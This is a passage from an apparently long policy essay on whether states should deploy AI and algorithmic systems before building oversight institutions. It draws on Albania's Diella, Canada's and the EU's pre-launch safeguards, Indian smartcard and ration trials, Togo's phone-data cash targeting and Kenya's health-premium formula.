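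An ordinary institution brought the case. Albania set up a special anti-corruption prosecution unit in 2019, and the newspaper Koha reports that it has also arrested a former president and the mayor of Tirana. Rama's own figures point the same way. In a speech that the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* published on 17 November 2026, he said that direct negotiation without a competition made up 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 and only 2.4% last year. If so, Albania made that improvement before AI had any role in awarding contracts. (Rama chose the last year before his party took office as the baseline, and a rigged tender that an agency advertises properly would not show up in the 2.4%.)

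More than a year after the announcement, the system that was supposed to award the tenders doesn't exist. In the same speech, Rama said the government was ready to begin work on a new electronic procurement platform. Diella is supposed to pull each company's documents from over 40 public registers and help write specifications, estimate budgets and examine bids. According to the government's summary, humans will still make the decisions. A week earlier, 24 Orë's *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* had quoted him as aiming to run procurement entirely with AI. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reported that in September the economy minister had set autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement, at a ceremony where the state's central purchasing body signed an agreement with the United Nations agency UNOPS for six months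 of technical support. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

Diella did at least prompt some oversight. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers challenged the presidential decrees behind the appointment, which gave the Constitutional Court its first case on AI. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the challenge, partly because the lawmakers lacked standing, and left the decrees in force. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the judges also said AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. This implies that a chatbot cannot be held responsible for a bad contract. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, is also suing. She says she agreed to one year as an assistant on e-Albania,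 not to a cabinet post. The government denies misusing her likeness.

### Who pays for the learning

Bisha had a contract, but most people affected by a government system in its early stages never agreed to its use, and if it fails, they are harmed while the state learns. Advocates of early deployment can reply that nobody agreed to the paper system either, and that a family missing from the old register did not consent to wait two more years while the government set up a regulator.

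That is a good reply to anyone who thinks waiting is neutral, but it doesn't cover people whom the new system makes worse off. In the earlier example, the good software misses 20,000 households where the paper system missed 30,000. Suppose 8,000 of those 20,000 used to get the grant. The software then reaches 18,000 new households and drops those 8,000, for a net gain of 10,000. It's hard to see why the 8,000 should accept that gain as a reason for losing their grants.

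The ministry could avoid this by using the software only to add people at first. It would pay the newly found households as well as everyone on the old list, so only the 12,000 whom both systems miss would go without. This costs more, since the state keeps paying people whom the paper list wrongly let in, but it shifts the burden of learning from the claimants to the government, which chose to experiment. The ministry would also have to check a sample of households in person, because otherwise people would suffer from mistakes that officials learn nothing from.

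Governments that buy software to cut spending will dislike this rule, but their systems need it most. A digital ID programme can do something similar by accepting the old papers until the new card is reliable. Police have no equivalent for face recognition, because a match can only add suspects. A force that doesn't test the system on volunteers first will find its mistakes by stopping the wrong people.

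## The case for a minimum set of safeguards

Many of the harms described so far had fairly simple remedies. Even without a national regulator, Serbia could have let social workers overrule the Social Card registry, and Telangana could have written a right of inspection into its contract with Posidex.

Because of cases like these, supporters of the third position want a state to complete a short list of checks before it uses an AI system. They want stricter checks for systems with more power over people, and say the state could set up the remaining oversight institutions while the system is in use.

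### What a short delay is worth

In the earlier example, a ministry is two years away from a full set of oversight institutions. Its new software is equally likely to reach 10,000 more households each month than the paper system or 15,000 fewer.

Launching today with nobody checking the software would lose an average of 60,000 payments over the two years, and waiting would gain nothing. If the ministry instead spends six months on a short list of checks, including a test that catches bad software, it gains 180,000 payments if the software is good and loses none if it is bad, an average gain of 90,000.

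The test can be worthwhile even if it is fairly poor. Bad software that passes it would lose 270,000 payments over the remaining eighteen months, so the ministry would break even with a test that catches one bad system in three and never rejects a good one.

Much of the benefit comes from being able to switch off bad software. A ministry that launched today but switched the software off after six months if it proved bad would gain 75,000 payments on average, nearly as much as the one that tested first. But in the bad case, an extra 15,000 households would go without their grant for those six months, which a test on old records would have prevented.

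### Good enough governance

The idea of settling for an incomplete standard comes from development policy. Merilee Grindle's *Good Enough Governance* (2004) counted the aspects of governance that the World Bank's *World Development Reports* listed for poor countries to get right. There were 45 in the 1997 report and 116 by 2002, although the categories overlap. Donors gave little guidance on which reforms were essential or which should come first. Countries seeking debt relief had to promise reforms in many of these areas at once.

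Grindle proposed aiming for *good enough governance*, meaning minimally acceptable performance that does not seriously hold back development and lets work against poverty go ahead. She drew partly on historical work by the economist Ha-Joon Chang, who had found that many supposed preconditions for development were consequences of it in today's rich countries. Those countries grew for a long time before they had professional bureaucracies or extensive welfare states.

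Citing Judith Tendler's research on public services, Grindle writes that simple procedures for telling people their rights and how to seek redress can significantly improve how providers perform, even while patronage continues in the rest of the civil service. This is a good reason to include notice and appeals in a minimum set of safeguards for government AI, though a village health worker may care more about a neighbour's complaint than a software company in the capital does.

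Grindle wanted priorities set country by country, with collapsed states working on basic order while countries such as India and Brazil took on harder reforms. A universal minimum set of safeguards for government AI departs from that advice. The best defence of it is that a wrongly cancelled ration card is no less harmful in a weak state, so the strictness of the checks should depend on the decision being made. A weak state can still adapt by choosing less dangerous systems.

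She also admitted that the meaning of "good enough" was unclear. When she later returned to the concept, she found it "not sufficient for guiding practice", according to The Broker's *Good enough governance revisited*. Her work explains why the list of safeguards should be short, but its contents have to come from other sources.

### Copied institutions and premature loads

Long lists of safeguards can fail even when governments adopt everything on them. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes two ways this happens. In *isomorphic mimicry*, a government wins approval by copying the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere, such as its laws and organisation chart, while the copy does little of its job. In *premature load bearing*, a new organisation fails because it gets overly complex tasks too soon.

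After violence in the early 2000s, an international mission to restore justice provided the Solomon Islands with a courthouse and a jail, each costing millions of dollars. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing because magistrates rarely visited. In 1996, researchers found 48% of teachers absent in the areas of rural India they surveyed. The government then paid for buildings, hiring and training, and enrolment rose. When researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48%.

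Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how long states would take to become capable if they kept progressing at their past speed. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. If it started at 1, it gained 1.5 points in those sixty years and would need another 300 to gain the remaining 7.5. This is a poor forecast, since few states progress at a constant speed and the scores rest on subjective ratings, but it shows how slow progress has been. That matters to anyone who wants a state to finish building its institutions before it uses any software.

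Governments win approval for mimicking working regulators, which makes it harder for advocates of building institutions first to tell a working regulator from one that exists only on paper. Building institutions first also gives a new regulator its heaviest job at the start, when it has to judge every ministry's plans without having handled a case. Pritchett (2019), in *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing*, wrote that adopting formal laws that only a highly capable administration could carry out "did not help, and in fact hurt". Advocates who insist on working institutions still have to explain how a regulator can learn its job before there is any government AI use to regulate.

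Deploying first has the same weakness, because a national benefits system also puts a load on institutions. It needs accurate registers, staff who can overrule it and an office that answers complaints, and a national launch tests all of them at once. Mozambique introduced an advanced information system for public money, and payments flowed more efficiently. But officials told researchers that the new laws and systems often fit their work poorly and required management skills they lacked, and that nobody had asked them what they needed. Governments can also copy the outward form of a working institution by adopting software. Albania, for example, gave the AI system Diella a seat in the cabinet before there was a procurement system for it to run.

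A short list fits this diagnosis better, since it requires less of the state and each item can be something an official demonstrates. But a ministry can copy a checklist even more easily than it can copy a regulator.

### What existing rules require before launch

Canada's rules are a good model of a list of safeguards that grows with the power of the system. One senior official answers for each system under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in 2025. Before launch, that official must publish the impact assessment, consult the department's lawyers, check data quality and set up tests for bias. If a company owns the software, the government must keep the right to open it, test it and bring in outside auditors.

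Further duties depend on the impact level. At Level I, where the effects are usually brief and reversible, software may decide alone and the department need not consult an expert. At Level III, a human must make the final decision and the department's top civil servant must approve the launch. At Level IV, where the effects are often irreversible, at least two experts review the system and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it.

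The Government of Canada's guidance closes one loophole by treating a pilot as a launch if its results affect real people. It also covers systems that show officers approximate matches from several databases, so a system like Samagra Vedika would have to comply in Canada. It does not cover chatbots that only direct people to government websites.

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. High-risk systems include many tools for welfare, biometrics and policing. Under the article as adopted in 2024, the body must describe how it will use the system, whom that could harm, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify a regulator.

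That duty has not started yet. It was due on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and access to essential services. The European delay looks a lot like the premature load that Pritchett and colleagues described in poor countries.

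UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, offers two voluntary tools. Its readiness assessment examines a country's laws, skills and infrastructure, which helps a government find gaps but does not show whether a particular system is safe. Its ethical impact assessment covers a single system. The UN's 2024 safeguards framework for digital public infrastructure contains principles and recommended steps for each stage of ID, payment and data-sharing projects. In Chile, the state purchasing agency issued Directive 44, which advises public bodies that buy AI.

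| Instrument | Applies to | Before launch | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive (2023 text) | Federal systems that make or support decisions about people | Published impact assessment, legal advice, bias testing, right to inspect; more review and approval at higher levels | Internal government rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies' use of high-risk AI | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights, notified to a regulator | Law, from 2 December 2027 |
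| UNESCO readiness assessment | A whole country | No check on individual systems | Voluntary |
| UNESCO ethical impact assessment | One AI system | Study of possible harms and how to limit them | Voluntary |
| UN safeguards framework | Digital ID, payments and data sharing | Recommended steps from planning onwards | Voluntary |
| Chile's Directive 44 | Public purchases of AI | Advice to buyers | Guidance |

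### The common core

These instruments overlap enough to suggest a core of seven safeguards. Some of the seven appear in only some of the instruments, and are included because of the failures in Telangana, Serbia, Uganda and South Africa.

1. A named official answers for the system, so that ministers cannot blame the software.
2. A law or regulation allows this agency to use this data for this purpose. A full data protection act can come later.
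3. The agency measures errors on a sample of local records and publishes both exclusion and inclusion error. Canada's 2023 text required tests for bias but did not mention accuracy. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, added it.
4. The contract lets the state inspect the software, show it to an outside auditor, and leave with its data. Canada's 2023 text secures the first two but has nothing on leaving, which is what South Africa needed when it wanted to replace the company that paid its grants.
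5. People learn in a language they use that software is involved, and anyone it counts against learns which record was responsible.
6. A person with authority to correct the record and change the result hears appeals. The Canadian proposals also had departments log complaints and the cases in which staff overrule the system, then use those logs to find faults.
7. Someone can switch the system off, and the office can keep working without it. Canada requires continuity plans for systems above the lowest impact level, but its 2023 text contains no explicit duty to shut down a harmful one.

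The safeguards depend on each other. An appeal achieves little if the contract prevents officials from finding out why the software refused someone, and nobody will use the power to stop using the software if there is no paper process to return to.

The safeguards should apply more strictly to systems that can do more harm to people. A chatbot that gives office hours might need only an official who answers for it and a notice that it can be wrong. Software that adds households to a benefit list needs an error test, but a mistake leaves most people no worse off. If software can refuse or cancel a benefit, all seven safeguards should apply in full, and officials should visit a sample of the households it would remove before anyone loses money. ID systems that people need for every service, and police tools that can lead to an arrest, need a specific vote in the legislature and a reviewer from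 outside the agency. Some uses may be too dangerous to allow even with every safeguard in place.

Canada's directive shows how hard it is to decide which systems need safeguards. It excludes systems that apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because they do not replace human judgment. But Uganda's old-age grant had a clear age rule, and the 81-year-old woman whose card gave the wrong birth year would have failed it. Wrong data can exclude an eligible person even when the rule is simple, so the minimum safeguards should apply to any system that can refuse someone.

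### Would the list become a licence to deploy?

Critics can say that a ministry will fill in the forms, launch the system, and cite the forms when someone complains. Vilas Dhar makes a similar point in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues. When nearly every government can show a commitment, Dhar writes, "Recognition begins to stand in for remedy."

There is some evidence that checks before launch change what agencies build. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials from federal, state and local agencies. Specialists in areas such as data protection could veto projects, and some interviewees said they cut back a project's scope before showing it to them. But project teams consulted the specialists mainly when something changed, such as a new type of data, and oversight did not generally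 continue after approval. Six people from one course on AI cannot represent the German state, although Germany has far more experience with such reviews than most countries in this debate.

Canada's scoring system also has weaknesses. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about their efforts to reduce it. A project with 130 risk points scores 77%, which puts it at Level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The project then scores about 65%, or Level III, and under the 2023 rules its launch no longer needs ministers' approval. The Government of Canada also tells departments that do not know the answer to a question to pick the lowest-scoring option, which can lower the risk score of a department that knows little about its project.

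Exemptions weaken the list further. Canada's directive does not cover national security systems or the Canada Revenue Agency, and it covers software from before April 2020 only if a department significantly modifies it. In the law journal *Lex Electronica*, Mabkhout uses the directive as an example of rules that guide officials but are not truly legally binding.

The best way to prevent a government from copying only the form of a safeguard is to check that it works before counting it. A ministry could submit fifty test appeals based on known errors and publish how many its staff corrected and how long they took. It could also switch the system off for a day to see whether its offices can still pay people. Pritchett and colleagues see promise in a similar approach to aid, in which donors pay for results that a third party has verified and let the government choose how to achieve them. A funder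 of a digital ID system could hold back part of its money until the test appeals succeed. Someone other than the ministry would need to verify the results, since the ministry has an interest in them.

A second answer addresses the worry that the remaining institutions will never be created. Permission to run a system could expire after, say, two years unless the state has by then created the regulator or audit powers it postponed. Europe's experience is a warning. Dhar notes that the AI Act alone accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections countries have gained since the index's first edition, and its main duties for governments have now slipped by sixteen months. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could also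 object that the delay solves nothing.

An expiry date for a government AI system is useful only if the system shuts down when the government does nothing. Ministers could still extend the date, but they would have to do so in public. For a benefits system, the old process would also have to be ready to take over. Otherwise a shutdown would harm the people who depend on the payments, and no minister would let the system expire.

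## Do people gain from systems deployed early?

The ministry in the earlier example had to guess whether its software would reach more people than its paper system. Researchers in India and Togo have measured something close to this. Their results differ a lot, even between two Indian states that both checked fingerprints. How each government introduced its system seems to explain more of the difference than the technology does.

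### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India that then included Telangana, ran two large welfare schemes for rural people. NREGS guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. The other scheme pays small monthly pensions to poor people who are old, widowed or disabled. Wages from NREGS went through the post office, and workers who could not read often left their papers with the official who ran the worksite, who collected the cash. The same official recorded how much work each person had done. If someone earned 100 rupees, the official could report 150, hand over 90 and keep 60.

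The state wanted to replace this with smartcards that stored a person's photograph and fingerprints. Under the new system, a bank's contractor hired someone in the village, usually a woman, to hand out the money. Her machine picked one of the recipient's ten fingers at random to scan, compared the scan with the record on the card and printed a receipt.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, studied a rollout in which a lottery decided which places got the system first. It covered eight districts with about 19 million rural people. The lottery put 112 subdistricts in the first wave and 45 in the last, with a buffer group in between, which left more than two years to compare the first wave with the last. In 2012 the team interviewed 8,114 households and compared their answers with the government's payment records. The study compared whole areas, whether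 or not each household had received a card, and only about half of the payments in first-wave areas used cards by then. The results therefore show the effect of a government's decision to introduce such a system, including any delays in carrying it out.

People gained on almost everything the team measured. Collecting each payment took workers 112 minutes in the comparison areas and 22 minutes less in the first-wave areas. Workers in the first-wave areas also got their money 6 to 10 days sooner than those in the comparison areas, who waited 34 days on average, though the law allows only 14. Households reported earning 24% more from the work scheme while the government spent about the same, so less money was going missing. The team estimates that 31% of the money leaked in the comparison areas and 18% in the first-wave areas. Leakage from pensions fell from roughly 6% to 3%.

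The 31% and 18% figures are less certain than they look. Households held nearly two job cards each on average, so the team had to scale up the official records to estimate what the government had paid per household, which added noise. The gap between the two figures has a p-value of 0.11, so a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 11% of the time if smartcards made no difference. The 24% rise in reported earnings is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that adjustment.

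In Andhra Pradesh, the share of households that got work rose by 7 percentage points from 42% after the state introduced fingerprint checks, which critics had expected to shut people out. Officials had been claiming wages in the names of real people who never worked and didn't know their names were being used. Once those people had cards, anyone else would have struggled to collect the money. A budget cap seems to have kept officials from inventing more work elsewhere, so they gave cardholders actual jobs.

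The trial is weaker support for launching early than it first appears, because it did not measure how people fared during the project's first years. The project began in 2006, but by late 2009 the banks in eight districts had made so little progress that the state started again there, with banks that had already introduced smartcards in other districts. The experiment took place in those eight districts, after the state had solved the main problems elsewhere.

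Local officials, who were losing the money they had been taking, passed bad stories about smartcards up to politicians and very few good ones, and in 2013 the state nearly scrapped the project. It kept the cards partly because of the trial's results and because, in a survey, 90% of the workers who had used or enrolled for them preferred them to the old system. Without the survey, the politicians would have heard mostly from those officials.

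### Ration shops in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, reformed its food rations in two phases, according to Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, in which the same three economists answer their critics. In the first phase, the state put electronic machines in ration shops. Households had to get an Aadhaar ID number, link it to their ration account and scan a finger to collect food.

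A lottery again decided which places got the machines first. The experiment covered 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries, according to the team's 2020 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. On its own, the fingerprint check did not reduce leakage, and it made collecting food slightly more trouble for the average household. People who had no Aadhaar number linked to their account at the start, nearly a quarter of the total, lost about 10% of their benefits.

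In the second phase, the state used the machines' records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. If a shop had received 100 kilograms and its machine recorded sales of 80, officials assumed that it had 20 left and sent 20 less the next time. Dealers who had sold the missing grain on the side now had less to hand out, but they could pass the shortage on to their customers. Both leakage and the amount of food people received fell sharply. The state did not assign this phase by lottery, so the evidence on it is weaker than on the first.

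Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) conclude in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, the final version of the study, that corruption fell but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to subsidised food at some point during the reforms. Some may have regained it, since the figure includes anyone cut off temporarily. That is still a very large number of people to go without it for any length of time.

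Other reports from Jharkhand are grimmer but harder to interpret. Scroll.in reported an analysis of government data by the economist Jean Drèze, who found that cardholders in Ranchi district received only 49% of their entitlement after the state made fingerprint checks compulsory. That figure has no comparison group, and rations may also have fallen short before the machines arrived. The trial is a better guide to what the machines changed, but Drèze's figure shows how little food some people were getting. The Wire reported that Jharkhand's chief secretary announced in March 2017 that the state would cancel every ration card without a linked Aadhaar number. The food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled one family's card for this reason, and a member of that family later died.

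### Why the two states got different results

Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand differed most obviously in how they treated people without a working card or number. Andhra Pradesh moved a village to the new system once at least 40% of its beneficiaries had enrolled, and the woman with the machine used a paper list to pay the others in cash. Jharkhand required the Aadhaar link for food, and people without it got less.

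The governments also changed different things. Andhra Pradesh moved payments from a distant post office to the village and took the cash out of the hands of the officials who had been stealing it. Muralidharan and colleagues found that payments in converted villages sped up just as much for people without cards as for people with them, so the fingerprints probably had little effect on speed. Leakage fell only among people who had cards. The lottery did not decide who got a card within a village, so these comparisons are only suggestive. Jharkhand put a machine in the existing shop, which gave customers an extra step and few of the benefits of a new payment system.

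Fingerprint checks also stop some kinds of theft better than others. They prove that a person was there, which makes it harder for an official to collect wages for someone who never worked. They do much less to stop a ration dealer who scans a customer's finger and then hands over four kilograms instead of five.

Spending in Andhra Pradesh stayed about the same, so workers and pensioners received whatever officials no longer took. Jharkhand's second phase cut deliveries, and the state kept the grain it didn't send. A government that wants software to cut its spending is closer to Jharkhand's position than to Andhra Pradesh's.

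Two states are too few to tell how much each of these differences mattered. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* points out that Andhra Pradesh also had more administrative capacity than many other Indian states and put a great deal of political effort into the project, and that others might struggle to follow. This matters outside India too, because the Indian government has promoted Aadhaar to other countries as a core piece of digital public infrastructure, as The Wire's *Digital Exclusion* describes.

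### Finding poor people by their phones

Both Indian cases began with a working, if corrupt, system, but Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, had much less to replace. In April 2020, weeks after its first Covid cases, the government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme. It had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, contained no data on wealth. The voter roll listed people's occupations, so the government used it to identify informal workers around the capital, Lomé, and paid them about 20 dollars a month. Roughly 510,000 people received money in this first phase. They signed up by dialling a code that worked on the most basic phones, and were paid by phone.

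Later that year the government wanted to reach poor people in the countryside, with funding and help from the charity GiveDirectly. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped choose the recipients in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They started with public wealth estimates for every 2.4-kilometre square of the country, made from satellite images by a model trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries. They averaged these estimates, weighted by population, for each canton, the smallest administrative unit, and the government chose the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.

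The researchers next ranked people within those cantons. As they explain in The Conversation's *How AI helped deliver cash aid to many of the poorest people*, wealthy and poor people use their phones differently. In September 2020 interviewers called thousands of rural phone users and asked about their households and possessions. The researchers used the answers of 8,915 people to calculate a proxy means test, their measure of poverty. They then matched each person to records from Togo's two phone companies and computed hundreds of details about their phone use, such as how many people they called, which towers their calls went through, how often they called at night, and how much mobile money they moved.

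A machine-learning program used these details to build a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, until it could estimate the poverty measure from phone records alone. It then scored every subscriber in the country. The budget covered 29% of the people who registered in the chosen cantons, so the programme paid those with the lowest scores.

The scores matched the proxy means test only loosely, with a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler version that used only the places where people made calls reached 0.35, so much of what the full model had learned was where people live.

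To see whether this was better than the alternatives, the researchers simulated several methods on survey data and counted how many of the poorest 29% each one missed. The "nationwide" column describes a hypothetical programme for the whole country.

| Method | Rural Novissi: share of the poorest missed | Nationwide: share of the poorest missed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
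| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The paper's main result is that phone data reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21%, in relative terms, compared with the geographic options. In the rural programme, the error fell from 67% with cantons to 53% with phone data, a 21% reduction. In the nationwide simulation, it fell from 52% to 50%, a 4% reduction. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the whole range to the rural programme, where the reduction was actually 13 to 21%.

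In the nationwide simulation, the phone score missed 50% of the poorest people, compared with 46% for an index of household assets and 37% for a proxy means test, so its error was 9 to 35% higher. Togo could not have used either alternative in 2020 because both need up-to-date information on every household, which the country did not have. The simulation also favors the proxy means test by assuming perfect calibration, although these tests become less accurate as they age.

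The phone score was the better choice for a government with no register, and it was available within months. A government with a good register would do worse by switching to it. The phone score also missed more than half of the people it was meant to find.

The rural column rests on a weak benchmark. Interviewers could not ask about household spending over the phone, so the researchers judged every method against the proxy means test, which is itself an estimate. Nationally, the test explains about 48% of the variation in household consumption, but a version built only for rural households explained 17%. Some of the people whom the phone score "missed", and some whom it "found", may therefore not have been among the poorest.

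Researchers ran a trial to test whether the money helped. It covered 49,083 people in Togo's Savanes region, according to *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that people in the rural programme received five monthly payments. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), Aiken, Bellue and colleagues found that recipients had better food security and mental health and felt better off. The final version, published in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2025, reported the same gains.

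The trial randomised the payments but not the method of choosing recipients, so it shows that the payments did some good but not that the phone score sent them to the right people. The gains that people reported in the survey did not show up when the researchers tried to measure them from phone records. A ministry that monitored the programme with phone data alone might therefore have concluded that the money made no difference.

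### A privacy law and nobody to enforce it

Togo had a data protection law when Novissi began, but no authority to enforce it. Journal Officiel de la République Togolaise (2019) published the law on 29 October 2019, about five months before the programme started. It covered the state as well as companies and gave people rights to see, correct and delete their data and to object to its use. The law also required the government to set up a data protection authority, the IPDCP, which Data Protection Africa's *Togolese Republic* lists as not yet established. According to Jumelages-Partenariats' *Togo/ Digital* (2025), the IPDCP became operational a few months before its official launch on 28 March 2025. The rural payments had ended more than three years before the launch.

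An authority would have had plenty to examine. The phone companies handed over records for 5.8 million subscribers in 2020, showing whom they called, when, and through which tower. The researchers obtained consent from the people they surveyed, but the model scored every subscriber, most of whom had never been interviewed. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and kept the data on secure university servers, but they acknowledge that others can often still identify some of the people in such data.

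An ethics committee at the University of California, Berkeley, rather than one in Togo, approved the plan for handling the data. The researchers who built the score also evaluated it. They deserve credit for publishing a 53% error rate, since Telangana's government published no such figure for its ration software, but a programme should not have to depend on its designers' candour.

It's hard to argue that Togo should have waited for a data protection authority. Even a two-year delay would have outlasted the emergency, and the wait would in fact have been about five years. But asking how long the records would be kept and who else could see them didn't require an authority. A parliamentary committee could have done it in an afternoon. Togo First's *Togo adds video surveillance registration to public services platform* (2026) reports that the authority, the IPDCP, has required government agencies,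 businesses and individuals to register their video surveillance systems since March 2026.

### What the averages leave out

Muralidharan and colleagues looked for people who had lost out in Andhra Pradesh and found no group that had. From the worst-off households to the best-off, those in the smartcard areas did at least as well as those at the same point in the distribution in the comparison areas. This is reassuring, but it does not prove that nobody was harmed. If one widow lost her pension and her neighbour started to receive one, the distribution would look the same even though the first widow had lost her income. The researchers accept that they cannot identify effects on individuals this way. They also drew their sample from official lists of job-card holders and pensioners, so the survey provides little information about poor people who were on neither list.

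Novissi lost eligible people both at registration and when the algorithm selected recipients. Aiken and colleagues estimate that about 40% of eligible people tried to register. Of those who tried, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. The algorithm then selected 47% of the poorest. If these steps were independent, which is not quite true, only about 14 in every 100 of the poorest people would have passed all three. Some people also had no score because their SIM cards were too new or too little used. A perfect algorithm would have raised the 14 to about 29, so most of the exclusion would have remained.

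The fairness audit also covered only people already in the phone records. It found that the score did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but it could not count the women whom the phone requirement kept out. In rural Togo, 33% of women owned a phone, against 71% of men. People could register with a borrowed phone if they had their own SIM card, which helped some women without phones.

This problem also arises outside Togo. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested a similar method in Afghanistan and found that, among households with phones, it identified the very poor nearly as accurately as surveys of assets or consumption did. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) found that the performance of Togo's model also varied by region, which a single national error rate doesn't show.

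The gains can also fade. Researchers trained Togo's model on a survey from just before the payments began. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10 to 14%, nearly as much as the phone score had gained over choosing by area. A ministry that bought such a system and didn't update it would lose most of the benefit in under two years, and would need another survey to notice.

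### What went with the gains

The best evidence is for keeping the old way of paying people. Andhra Pradesh let people collect money without a fingerprint, which the research team at first saw as a loophole. It did let some fraud continue. About 11% of the households on the work scheme's lists in the comparison areas did not exist or had moved away, and the new system did not measurably reduce that share. The team later concluded that this fraud was probably worth accepting, because the exception kept genuine claimants from losing their money when a card or a machine failed. 60% of workers worried that the machine would not read their fingerprint.

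This fits the earlier suggestion that a ministry should at first use software only to add people to a programme. Novissi did this in a way, by paying rural people who had been getting nothing from it. Jharkhand is a warning because it made the new check compulsory and then used the resulting records to cut supplies before dealers and customers had adjusted.

Surveys conducted outside the system also mattered. In Andhra Pradesh, a survey showed politicians that most people liked the cards, and in Togo, one picked up benefits that the phone records missed. Governments can budget for such surveys. Andhra Pradesh's new payment system cost about 4 million dollars a year for the work scheme in the study area and reduced leakage by an estimated 38.5 million dollars, so the state could have paid for a regular survey many times over.

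There is less evidence for complaint lines. The Indian trials varied the payment system and the ID check, so they don't show how much a complaint line adds. One might help most during registration. In Togo, 28% of the people who tried to register gave up or failed, and many of them would probably have registered if someone had talked them through the menu. A complaint line would not have helped the larger number of people who never heard about the programme.

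## Would testing before launch catch the errors?

A test in Kenya caught the errors before launch. In late September 2024, consultants warned the government that its new formula for setting health insurance premiums was likely to get poor people's incomes wrong. Officials launched it on 1 October anyway. Journalists have since rebuilt the formula and measured its errors, so it is possible to work out what officials could have known and when.

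The premiums go to the Social Health Authority (SHA), which replaced an older national fund. Under that fund, employers deducted contributions from salaries, and informal workers could join for a flat 500 shillings a month, a little under four dollars. Registration is now compulsory. Households pay 2.75% of their income, and at least 300 shillings a month, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). Employers still deduct the money from salaries, but 83% of Kenyan workers work informally and have no reliable record of what they earn, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication. The SHA therefore has to estimate their income.

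Peris Nduta, a mother of four, washes clothes for a living near a landfill in Nairobi. She put off registering until she badly broke her leg in a fall and the hospital gave her the questionnaire. The SHA set her premium at 650 shillings a month and asked for the full year's 7,800 shillings upfront. At a rate of 2.75%, that premium implies a household income of about 23,600 shillings a month. Her friends raised less than half of the 7,800, and the hospital sent her home and operated a week later.

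### How the formula works

Kenya's formula is a proxy means test, like the one used as the measure of poverty in Togo. It uses 43 details about a household, including the gender of its head, the material of its roof and whether it owns a radio. The SHA derived the weight of each detail from the 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey, which recorded the belongings and spending of about 17,000 households. Statisticians can use the spending data to estimate each household's *consumption*, the total value of what it uses. Economists often prefer consumption to income because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings.

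The SHA used linear regression, which gives every detail a weight and adds the weights up. It chose the weights by *least squares*, which makes the sum of the squared errors across the surveyed households as small as possible. Urban and rural households have separate sets of weights, because an extra room may be a better sign of wealth in a city than in a village.

The formula predicts the logarithm of consumption per person, which keeps a few very rich households from dominating the fit. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so each answer raises or lowers the estimate by a percentage.

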